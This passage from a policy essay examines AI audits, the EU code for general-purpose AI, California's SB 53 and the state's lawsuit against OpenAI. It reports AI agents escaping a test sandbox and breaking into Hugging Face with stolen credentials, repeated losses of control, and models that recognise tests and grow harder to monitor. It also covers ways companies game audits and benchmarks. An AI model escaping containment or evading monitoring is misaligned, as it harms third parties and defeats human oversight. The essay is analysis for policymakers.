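A company can get a lenient auditor without bribing anyone, by asking several firms how they would test its model and hiring the one with the easiest plan. That firm may sincerely believe its plan is adequate. Standard contracts would help, because the company could no longer bargain over access or the right to publish.

Another safeguard is to limit how much an auditor can earn from one client. Other professions often question a firm's independence once one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An AI auditor with five equally large clients would get 20% of its fees from each, so such a limit would be hard to apply until auditors had more clients or other work.

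Alder could also exclude its weak areas from the audit. If the contract covers only biology and the public chatbot, the report can be accurate but omit hacking and the models that Alder's own staff use. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors widen their inquiry when they find something worrying, and would have them list what they could not examine. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

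Illinois makes this harder by fixing the subject of the audit in law, but the company still writes the framework that the auditor checks. The bill requires thresholds for catastrophic risks, including some cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and lets the company decide how high each threshold is. If Alder sets its cyber threshold so high that no model will reach it, an auditor can correctly report that Alder followed its own rules.

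An old audit can also lend credibility to a new product. Suppose auditors examine Alder's model in March, when it can't browse the internet, and Alder adds browsing in May. The model is the same, but it can now do things that nobody audited. If Alder still calls it "independently audited", readers will assume the audit covered the version they are using. Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion specify the model version and safeguards it applies to, and that it lapse or drop to a lower level after a significant change.

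The easiest way to game an audit is to publish only a favourable summary. Illinois requires the company to publish the auditor's report as well, but lets it black out what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper notes that the state also receives the redacted version and has no explicit right to see the original. Suppose the auditor finds three serious breaches and Alder blacks out the details of two on security grounds. Alder has to describe the kind of material it removed and give a reason, as far as security allows, but officials may have no way to check that reason. The law could usefully adopt SecureBio's practice of stating whether a removal affects its conclusions.

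### Security, cost and the shortage of auditors

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. An auditor who can copy a model's weights could leak them or lose them to a thief, and one who works for several companies might pass on their secrets. The Illinois bill lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on company premises. These protections are reasonable, but a company could also use them to make a thorough audit very slow. Software that lets auditors run tests without seeing the model or revealing their questions to the company might eventually help both sides. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

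Cost is a weaker objection to audits for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. For Anthropic, $1 million is about 0.01% of its computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026. The burden on staff may matter more, especially just before a release. If audits are voluntary, careful companies will also spend money and staff time that less careful rivals save, which is an argument for making audits mandatory for everyone.

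The shortage of auditors is the hardest of these problems to solve quickly. Many people who understand advanced models have worked for the companies that make them, and many own shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, let other experts take part if they disclose their holdings, and give recent employees only narrow technical tasks. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in more auditing as well as experience of how hard it is.

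A shortage of auditors can make them more independent for a while, because a team with a waiting list can replace a client it loses. But from 2028 the Illinois law will require every large developer it covers to have an audit each year, and new firms will probably enter the market to meet the demand. If developers can hire any qualified firm, some firms may compete on price and leniency, as Gujarat's auditors did when they sold reports for less than the cost of an honest inspection.

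## The European Union's code for general-purpose AI and a proposed taxonomy of judgement calls

Illinois will rely on private auditors to check what AI developers promise, while the European Union has developers report to a public regulator, the AI Office. The Office is part of the European Commission and can test models itself. A false statement to the Office is riskier for a developer than one in a press release, because the EU's AI Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information.

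### Who reports, and who signed

The Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced abilities. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group, and the European Commission can add others. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it belongs. Companies that offer such models in the EU must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

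The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides it. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission has confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance (Mondaq, *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*). A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

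Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it follows the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, so the Office can't assume Meta's documents will have the same headings as the signatories'.

The drafters assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

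### What the companies file

Each signatory sends the Office a framework, which sets out the company's general rules, and model reports, which apply those rules to particular models.

The framework has to describe and justify the company's *risk tiers* (levels of danger, much like capability thresholds) and its *acceptance criteria* (rules for deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead). It also describes the safeguards for each tier and estimates when the company will have a model that passes the highest tier its existing models have reached. Every revision needs a changelog that lists the changes and the reasons for them, like the one Anthropic already publishes.

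The model report describes the model, justifies the decision to release it, and gives the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It gives the test results and explains how the testers ran and scored each test. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. None of the three model reports from 2025 that Reed and colleagues examined contained a sample question or stated what would have changed its conclusion. The code calls for something close to both, but for the Office rather than the public.

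The code settles the headings of these documents more firmly than their content:

| Subject | What the code fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four that everyone must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Which other risks its model poses |
| Tiers | They must be measurable and based on capabilities, and the model must be below at least one of them | Which capabilities, and how high each tier is |
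| Tests | They must meet the state of the art, and the report must explain the method | Which tests to run |
| Release | The company must justify that the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | What "acceptable" means, and how large a margin is enough |

Two companies can therefore report under the same headings and mean different things. Alder might set its next biology tier at a model that helps a science graduate make a known pathogen, and Birch at a model that designs a new one without human help. Both can report that their models are below the next tier. The requirement to have a tier above the current model doesn't help much, because Birch can meet it by choosing a tier that no model will reach for years. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025) summary of the code, signatories decide whether to proceed based on their own judgement of whether the risks are acceptable.

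The Office can at least object, since it sees Alder's and Birch's tiers side by side, with the reasons for each, and can ask Birch why its tier is so much higher. Few outsiders can do the same, because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only when publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. They can also remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Signatories must keep detailed records for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so the Office could reopen a claim long after the company had replaced the model.

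### "Similarly safe or safer"

Under the code, a company doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for a new model or publish a summary of its report if the model is *similarly safe or safer* compared with a reference model whose risks the company has already found acceptable. This avoids wasting scarce evaluators' time on repeating every test for a minor update.

In its model report to the Office, the company has to show that it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. It also has to show that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and that the company knows of no change in the model's design, abilities or safeguards that would raise the risk.

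A company could stretch the exemption by choosing an easy benchmark. OpenAI's o3 and o1 tied on the easier format of SecureBio's virology test, but o3 did better on the harder one. A company could cite only the first result to argue that o3 was no more dangerous than o1. Any test on which both models score near the maximum has the same defect. The code asks for state-of-the-art benchmarks, so the Office could reject such a test if its staff know it well enough to notice the problem.

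Small increases can also add up. Suppose the Office treats a rise of two points as minor, and a company compares each of six new models with the one before it. The sixth can then score 10 points higher than the first without any of them counting as more dangerous than the model before it. The Office could prevent this by requiring companies to compare each new model with the last one that outside evaluators tested.

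Benchmarks may also miss changes that increase risk. For example, a model becomes more dangerous if its developer lets thousands of copies exchange messages, even if its score on hacking questions stays the same. The code requires companies to consider such changes, but a company can overlook one more easily than it can falsify a score.

The exemption's main weakness is that it removes both the outside test and the public summary. If a company has wrongly judged a model to be similarly safe, only the Office can find out. Requiring the company to publish one sentence naming the reference model and the benchmarks would add little work.

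According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the code also lets companies go without outside evaluators if they can't find qualified ones after reasonable efforts. Qualified auditors are so scarce that this will sometimes happen. But a company that offers two weeks' access just before a release will have more trouble finding evaluators than one that offers three months.

### The Commission's powers and their use so far

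In May 2026 the Commission still depended on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered access to a new cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and restrict a model's access to the European market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, whereas the maximum for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million.

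So far the Commission has mainly used the mildest of these powers. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal questions, titled "Simple request for information", to more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Companies whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions about their stricter duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). According to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, the Office asked the largest companies how they use outside experts to test models and how they monitor models after release.

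The Commission sent a second round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the questions went out on a Friday in early November, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* gives the date as October. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

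Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A duty to report incidents can't produce a complete record if companies are unaware of some of them.

In early December, Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission's legal position is uncertain because the Act exempts some research and lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bloomberg's sources suggested that the break-ins might count as a failure to assess risks during internal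 research. The code supports that reading, since its signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

### A list of judgement calls

With access to documents and models, the Office will be able to see what a company did, but it may not be able to see which of the company's decisions depended on values rather than evidence. Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers constantly make such decisions, for example about what "safe" means, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing. If these decisions appear in a model report at all, they look like ordinary technical steps, so nobody thinks to challenge them.

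She proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points in a model's development that require a value judgement. The list could follow the stages in the code, from identifying risks to monitoring a released model. A company would find each of its decisions on the list and explain the principle behind it, but would remain free to decide as it liked. The Office could then compare companies' answers to the same question, see which positions are common, and ask companies that depart from them for their reasons.

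It matters who decides what goes on the list, because at present a company that doesn't regard something as a value judgement has no reason to explain it as one. Veale's *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act* had earlier similarly identified value judgements that the Commission's draft of the Act would leave to standards bodies. Martino Lena applies the idea to companies and would make it a permanent part of their reporting.

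### Refusals that count as correct answers

Two of Martino Lena's three examples come from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Astra sometimes refuses questions in tests of dangerous abilities, and a refusal doesn't show whether it could have answered. OpenAI counts these refusals as successes. Lena calls this a defensible choice to risk overstating an ability rather than missing it, but says the report on the model doesn't distinguish this choice from a technical step.

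OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is somewhat more open than that suggests. It explains that unadjusted scores can understate the model's abilities, and calls the adjusted score "a conservative upper bound on performance". A careful reader can tell from this that OpenAI would rather overstate those abilities than understate them. The card also says that earlier cards used the same rule, which helps readers compare OpenAI's models with one another.

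The rule still makes such comparisons unreliable. For example, two models might each be able to answer half of the questions on a 100-question test. If the older one refuses 10 questions and gets 45 of the other 90 right, its adjusted score is 55%. If the newer one refuses 50 and gets 25 right, its adjusted score is 75%. The newer model then looks far more dangerous, although it can answer no more of the questions than the older one. The error is on the safe side when a company is deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it also lets the company blame refusals for any worrying rise.

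Better evidence, such as results from a version of the model that has not learned to refuse, could make this judgement call less important. The choice of counting method hardly matters if every method puts the model on the same side of the threshold. When the methods put it on different sides, someone has to decide which error is worse, and an entry on the Office's list would be most useful in those cases.

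### Releasing a model that is harder to monitor

Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers have people or other models read this reasoning for signs of planned misbehaviour. Astra's system card reports that this monitoring had become harder and less reliable. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI released the model anyway, treated its alignment (its tendency to do what its developers intend) as the main safeguard, and said it would accept no further loss of the ability to monitor its reasoning.

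OpenAI revised the card's discussion of alignment on 9 September, six days after publishing it. It now warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and tells readers to consider the remaining failures, the evidence that the model can recognise tests, and the limits of monitoring. This is commendably frank, but it weakens the case for relying on alignment. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to find out whether it is aligned, so a developer that relies on alignment because it can read less of the reasoning also has less evidence that the model is aligned.

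A reader could easily miss all this in OpenAI's shorter safety overview, where OpenAI calls Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor. That claim is about how the model responds to challenging requests from users, and it can be true even as the company gets worse at noticing misbehaviour.

The Office could use an entry on its list to ask how much monitoring had deteriorated, by what measure, and what level would have stopped the release. The last two answers would make OpenAI's promise checkable. If monitors caught 90 of 100 planted cases of misbehaviour in the previous model and 75 in Astra (invented figures), a model in which they caught 74 would break the promise. Without a stated measure, OpenAI could switch to a different test and report that monitoring had not deteriorated.

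### Who gets to test before release

Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had tested the earlier Mythos Preview. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Martino Lena accepts that both decisions may have been made in good faith. She objects that the public has to rely on that good faith, because no rule required Anthropic to explain either decision.

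The EU's code calls for qualified independent evaluators, but it would not have required Anthropic to choose the British institute. In an entry on the list, a company could state which outside bodies tested the model, which had tested earlier models but not this one, and why the latter did not test it. The company might have a good reason, such as a shortage of time on both sides, or it might want to avoid a tester that had been critical. Over several releases, the Office could see whether a company tended to drop its toughest testers.

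### Would the list work?

Companies could answer every question with boilerplate. "We balanced safety and usefulness after careful consideration" is true of almost any decision, and it is too vague for the Commission to fine as misleading. METR (2025) has already released a model framework, based on the code, that anyone may copy. This saves small companies a lot of work, but the Office will learn little from polished text about how much thought went into it.

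The Office would get better answers by asking which alternatives the company rejected and how its choice affected the result. For example, a company could report its score with refusals counted as right, counted as wrong and left out. Alder's model from the discussion of STREAM, which gave 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 refusals, would score 90%, 60% and 86%. These figures take almost no work to produce, and readers could use them to compare Alder with a company that counts refusals differently.

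The Office's size is a harder problem. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The code's drafters wanted 100 in that unit. If ten companies each released three models a year and answered thirty questions about each, the Office would receive 900 answers. Forty people could read those, and short answers to fixed questions are easier to compare than long reports, but the staff could investigate only a few. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and ask for more capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. If the Office has to choose, it should probably give priority to hiring people who can rerun tests over people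 who would read companies' reasons.

The list could also go out of date. The drafters suggested reviewing the code about every two years, which is a long time in this field. The Office could publish the list as separate guidance and revise it more often. Even then, companies might treat anything missing from it as unimportant. An early draft of the code separated the main systemic risks from additional ones to consider, and critics objected that this made harms such as large-scale discrimination look optional. Ending the list with a question about any other decision of similar importance would help a little, though a company that wanted to hide such a decision would leave the answer blank.

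The Commission also might not keep such a list. Its first draft of a different code, on labelling AI-generated content, distinguished "AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" material, but the second draft dropped the distinction in March 2026. The Commission cited flexibility and a lighter burden on companies, while *What Counts as AI-Generated?* suggests that it had failed to find a workable definition. A list of judgement calls is easier to defend because it only has to identify the questions, but companies would make the same complaint about the burden.

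Comparing answers could even lower standards. If most companies release models that are hard to monitor, a company that refuses to do so will be the exception, and the Office may ask it to explain the difference when it should be asking the others. The Office would have to consider whether a company is more or less cautious than the others, as well as how much it differs.

Companies can also give comparable reasons for their decisions when the risks themselves can't be compared. Alder and Birch might both explain clearly why they released a model with weaker monitoring, and Alder's explanation might be better, but the Office would still not know whose model was more likely to do harm unnoticed. To find out, it would have to use its power to evaluate both models and run the same monitoring test on each.

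## American state law and California's case against OpenAI

The EU's AI Office can test a developer's models itself, but California has no regulator with that power. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, relies more on developers' own statements. It requires the largest companies to publish their safety promises and lets the state's attorney general sue them for breaking those promises or misleading the public about them. The law took effect in January 2026. In November the attorney general sued OpenAI, partly over its safety claims, but under older laws.

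### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers *frontier developers*, companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to *large* frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Most of the law concerns *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

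| Duty | Who | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Review every year; publish major changes within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a transparency report | All, but only large developers have to cover risk | By the release of a new or substantially changed model | The public |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
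| Report critical safety incidents | All | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The same office, or a suitable authority such as the police in urgent cases |

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside testers and the risks of using its own models internally. The company must also comply with the framework, whereas before SB 53 a developer that ignored its own policy mostly risked embarrassment.

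The law is stricter than some companies' policies about when a developer can disregard the danger of information that is already public. People must be able to find the information somewhere other than in another general-purpose AI model. So Alder can't discount its model's advice on weapons on the grounds that Birch's model already gives the same advice. Google DeepMind's framework, by contrast, lets the company consider rivals' models when it decides whether a release adds much risk.

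The law requires less in a transparency report than the name suggests. A smaller developer only has to state facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework. Alder might write: "We assessed the model under our framework and followed its release procedure. The model did not reach any of our thresholds. One outside firm took part." The attorney general could object that this is too short to be a summary, but the law sets no minimum length. These three sentences would earn almost no credit under the STREAM checklist.

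SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. There is an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. If Alder says that its monitors catch 90% of planted misbehaviour, and someone later finds an error in the carefully run test behind that figure, the exception should protect Alder. It should not protect Alder if its engineers had already warned that the monitors were often switched off.

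A large developer that breaks any of these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty clause does not mention them, so the state would probably need another law to punish one that lied.

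Employees are one of the few ways the state can learn that a company's practice differs from its framework. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain staff who tell the attorney general about a violation or a serious danger, and it requires large developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. These protections cover only people responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another department who notices the same problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

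New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. Its maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect in January 2027, so it did not apply to any 2026 incidents. A developer that operates in both states will in practice have to meet New York's deadline.

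### Why vague promises are safer

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, uses its title to describe the law's approach. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies check what the companies say. This is a sensible way to regulate a technology that changes faster than legislation, but a company's safety framework is useful to an inspector only if it is specific.

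Suppose Alder's framework promises not to release a model that completes the simulated network attack in more than 2 of 10 attempts until an outside team has approved the safeguards. Birch's framework says that it "carefully considers cyber risk and applies appropriate safeguards". Each company then releases a model that completes the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, without outside approval. Alder has broken its promise, and the attorney general could prove it with one test report and a release date. To win a case against Birch, he would have to persuade a court that its safeguards were not "appropriate", a word that Birch never defined.

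Alder's framework was better, yet only Alder is likely to pay a penalty. Its lawyers would have good reason to suggest using Birch's wording in the next edition. Alder might keep its promise precise for fear of losing customers or getting a bad outside grade, but SB 53 doesn't reward it for doing so. The good-faith exception doesn't help here because it covers only statements, not breaches of the framework. A company that honestly misreads its own rules can still face a penalty, though a smaller one if the violation is minor.

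The law also does little to make companies' promises comparable. Like the EU's code, it specifies which subjects a framework must cover but lets each company decide what to promise. If Alder and Birch both follow their frameworks perfectly, a reader learns only that each company did what it promised.

A company can also change its framework before a promise in it becomes inconvenient. SB 53 requires the company to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a major change. If Alder changed its rule on 1 March and released the model on 2 March, it could try to wait until 31 March to publish the change. The attorney general could argue that Alder had to comply with the framework it had already published, but the law doesn't specify which version applies until the new one is published. The state could close this gap by making changes take effect only on publication.

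### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misbehaviour that the company's framework seemed to require. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that combined high cyber ability with the ability to work independently for long periods.

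SB 53 improves on voluntary promises by legally requiring developers to follow their frameworks, so the dispute over OpenAI's compliance became a question of law. The critics could also make a specific allegation because they had OpenAI's published framework and its own classification of the model.

But the outcome depended on an unclear sentence that OpenAI had written. If a company can explain after a release what its framework was meant to say, an unclear promise protects it better than a clear one. OpenAI's staff may have intended that reading from the start, but outsiders had no way to know. The Midas Project could not ask a court to decide, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53.

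OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by stating both conditions in one sentence and naming the test for independent work. Readers could then have checked whether GPT-5.3-Codex had passed that test. They could also have objected to the second condition before OpenAI relied on it.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count as an incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was one of the clearest cases so far of a developer losing control of its systems. OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and reached the internet. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). State officials nonetheless said the attack fell below California's threshold for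 a mandatory report.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

| What the law counts | How it applies to the attack |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and a person dies or is hurt | Nobody was reported hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | No reported harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt |
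| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to bring out such deception | Arguable |

The last row comes closest to fitting the incident. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and the exception for tests probably would not apply, because the test was of hacking rather than deception. But the state would have to show deception, and a model can break out of a sandbox without deceiving anyone. The state would also have to show that the escape demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That is a matter of judgement, and a company judging its own incident has an obvious reason to conclude that it did not.

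Legislators had narrowed the definition on purpose. The California State Assembly analysis says that amendments limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This keeps minor faults from swamping the Office of Emergency Services. It also excludes most near misses, which are the incidents from which a regulator could learn before anybody gets hurt. (The section of SB 53 on whistleblowers uses a slightly wider definition, which includes a theft of weights that only damages property. The attack would not have met that one either.)

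OpenAI publicly announced the attack on 21 July anyway. But Hugging Face already knew about it, and a company is under much less pressure to disclose a break-in by its agents if the victim never notices. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, so a victim could at least alert the state. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review anyone else's.

Other parts of the law would not have filled the gap. A company must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to outsiders, and the agents ran on experimental models inside OpenAI. OpenAI had to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but those summaries are confidential. From 2027 the office will publish an annual count of incidents without naming companies. Its first report could show no critical incidents for the year in which hundreds of AI agents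 attacked another company, if no other event met the definition.

During California's investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. That was more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. Some of the incidents may not have been serious, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Readers also can't compare the figure with other developers' records. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have found unauthorised hacking by their own systems, but the three companies have no common definition of losing control. A company that counts every blocked attempt to leave a sandbox will report far more incidents than one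 that counts only successful attacks.

A better rule would require a report whenever a developer's model gains access to someone else's computer system without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. The company would report based on what happened, without first having to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. A short form would be enough for harmless cases. Even if all 80 of OpenAI's incidents qualified, a state office could read the reports.

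### The lawsuit of November 2026

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. He sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public and endangered it by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

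The safety claims that the state calls misleading are mostly about how OpenAI tests its models. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it:

- ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight;
- monitored its models robustly;
- used sandboxes strong enough to keep models from breaking out and causing damage;
- had appropriate safeguards throughout development.

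The complaint alleges that, despite these assurances, OpenAI removes some protections while it experiments with models, missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and failed to follow its own internal policies. The complaint notes that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

These descriptions are the state's, so much of the case will depend on OpenAI's exact words and when it used them. A claim that it tests its models in sandboxes would be true even if a sandbox failed, but a claim that it monitors every test would be false if some tests ran unmonitored. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, so specific promises about monitoring would be the hardest to defend. The word "robust"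 is easier to defend because a company can argue that a safeguard was robust and still failed once.

California's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its second treats OpenAI's testing as a *public nuisance*, a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to businesses and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing. OpenAI could lose on the nuisance claim even if everything it had said was true, so a victory for the state would not necessarily settle whether the company's safety claims were deceptive.

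The complaint's title page cites these older laws, not SB 53. The older laws have some practical advantages for the state. SB 53's ban covers statements about catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that a remark about sandboxes was not about an event that would kill more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. The Unfair Competition Law has no such limit, and under it the state doesn't have to prove that a company intended to deceive. It also lets a court order a company to change its behaviour, whereas SB 53 provides only for a penalty.

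IBTimes UK reports that California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so it would take 400 violations to match the maximum penalty for a single one under SB 53. The total depends on how the court counts violations. Twenty misleading statements would cost each defendant $50,000 if each statement counts as one violation, and far more if each person who read them does. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the conduct.

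OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that all the major AI developers had recognised. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. If every developer has trouble controlling its agents, that is relevant to whether OpenAI's testing was unreasonable. It is a weaker answer to the charge of deception, because a company can still mislead people by saying it has an industry-wide problem under control.

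The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The dispute shows a weakness in the "verify" half of SB 53. The law requires companies to keep unredacted versions of what they publish for five years, but it doesn't give officials an automatic right to read them, so the state may have to fight for documents in every dispute.

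The lawsuit's allegations have not been proved. IBTimes UK noted in November that no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke California law or created a public nuisance.

Other states have used consumer law against claims about ChatGPT itself. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts on 14 October, alleging that the company marketed the chatbot as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Florida had brought a similar case in June. A comprehensive federal AI bill is still before Congress (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*), and a federal law could override some state rules. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

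### An advertised error rate in Texas

A smaller case in Texas dealt more directly with how companies define their figures. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI product that summarised patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000 (a hallucination is a statement that the AI has made up). The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and could have misled the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty.

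Under the settlement, when Pieces advertises a measure like this one, it has to explain what the measure means and how it calculated the result. Without that information, the number is hard to interpret. If the 100,000 refers to individual statements and an average summary contains 50 of them, one severe error per 100,000 statements is one per 2,000 summaries, and a hospital that produces 1,000 summaries a day would get one every two days on average. The figure also depends on what Pieces counts as severe. If it counted only errors that could have killed someone, the figure would leave out a wrong dose of a mild painkiller.

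This remedy comes closer to making claims comparable than anything in SB 53, because a rival's customers could use the definition to ask for the same measurement. But the settlement binds only Pieces, so other companies can define their rates differently. Pieces can also avoid the duty by not advertising any figures.

The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, could take the same approach across the country. It can act against business claims that are likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the agency was investigating AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Investigating them does not amount to accusing them of wrongdoing. If the investigation ends in a settlement, making several large developers define their safety figures the same way would help readers more than a fine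 would.

### Does liability make claims truer?

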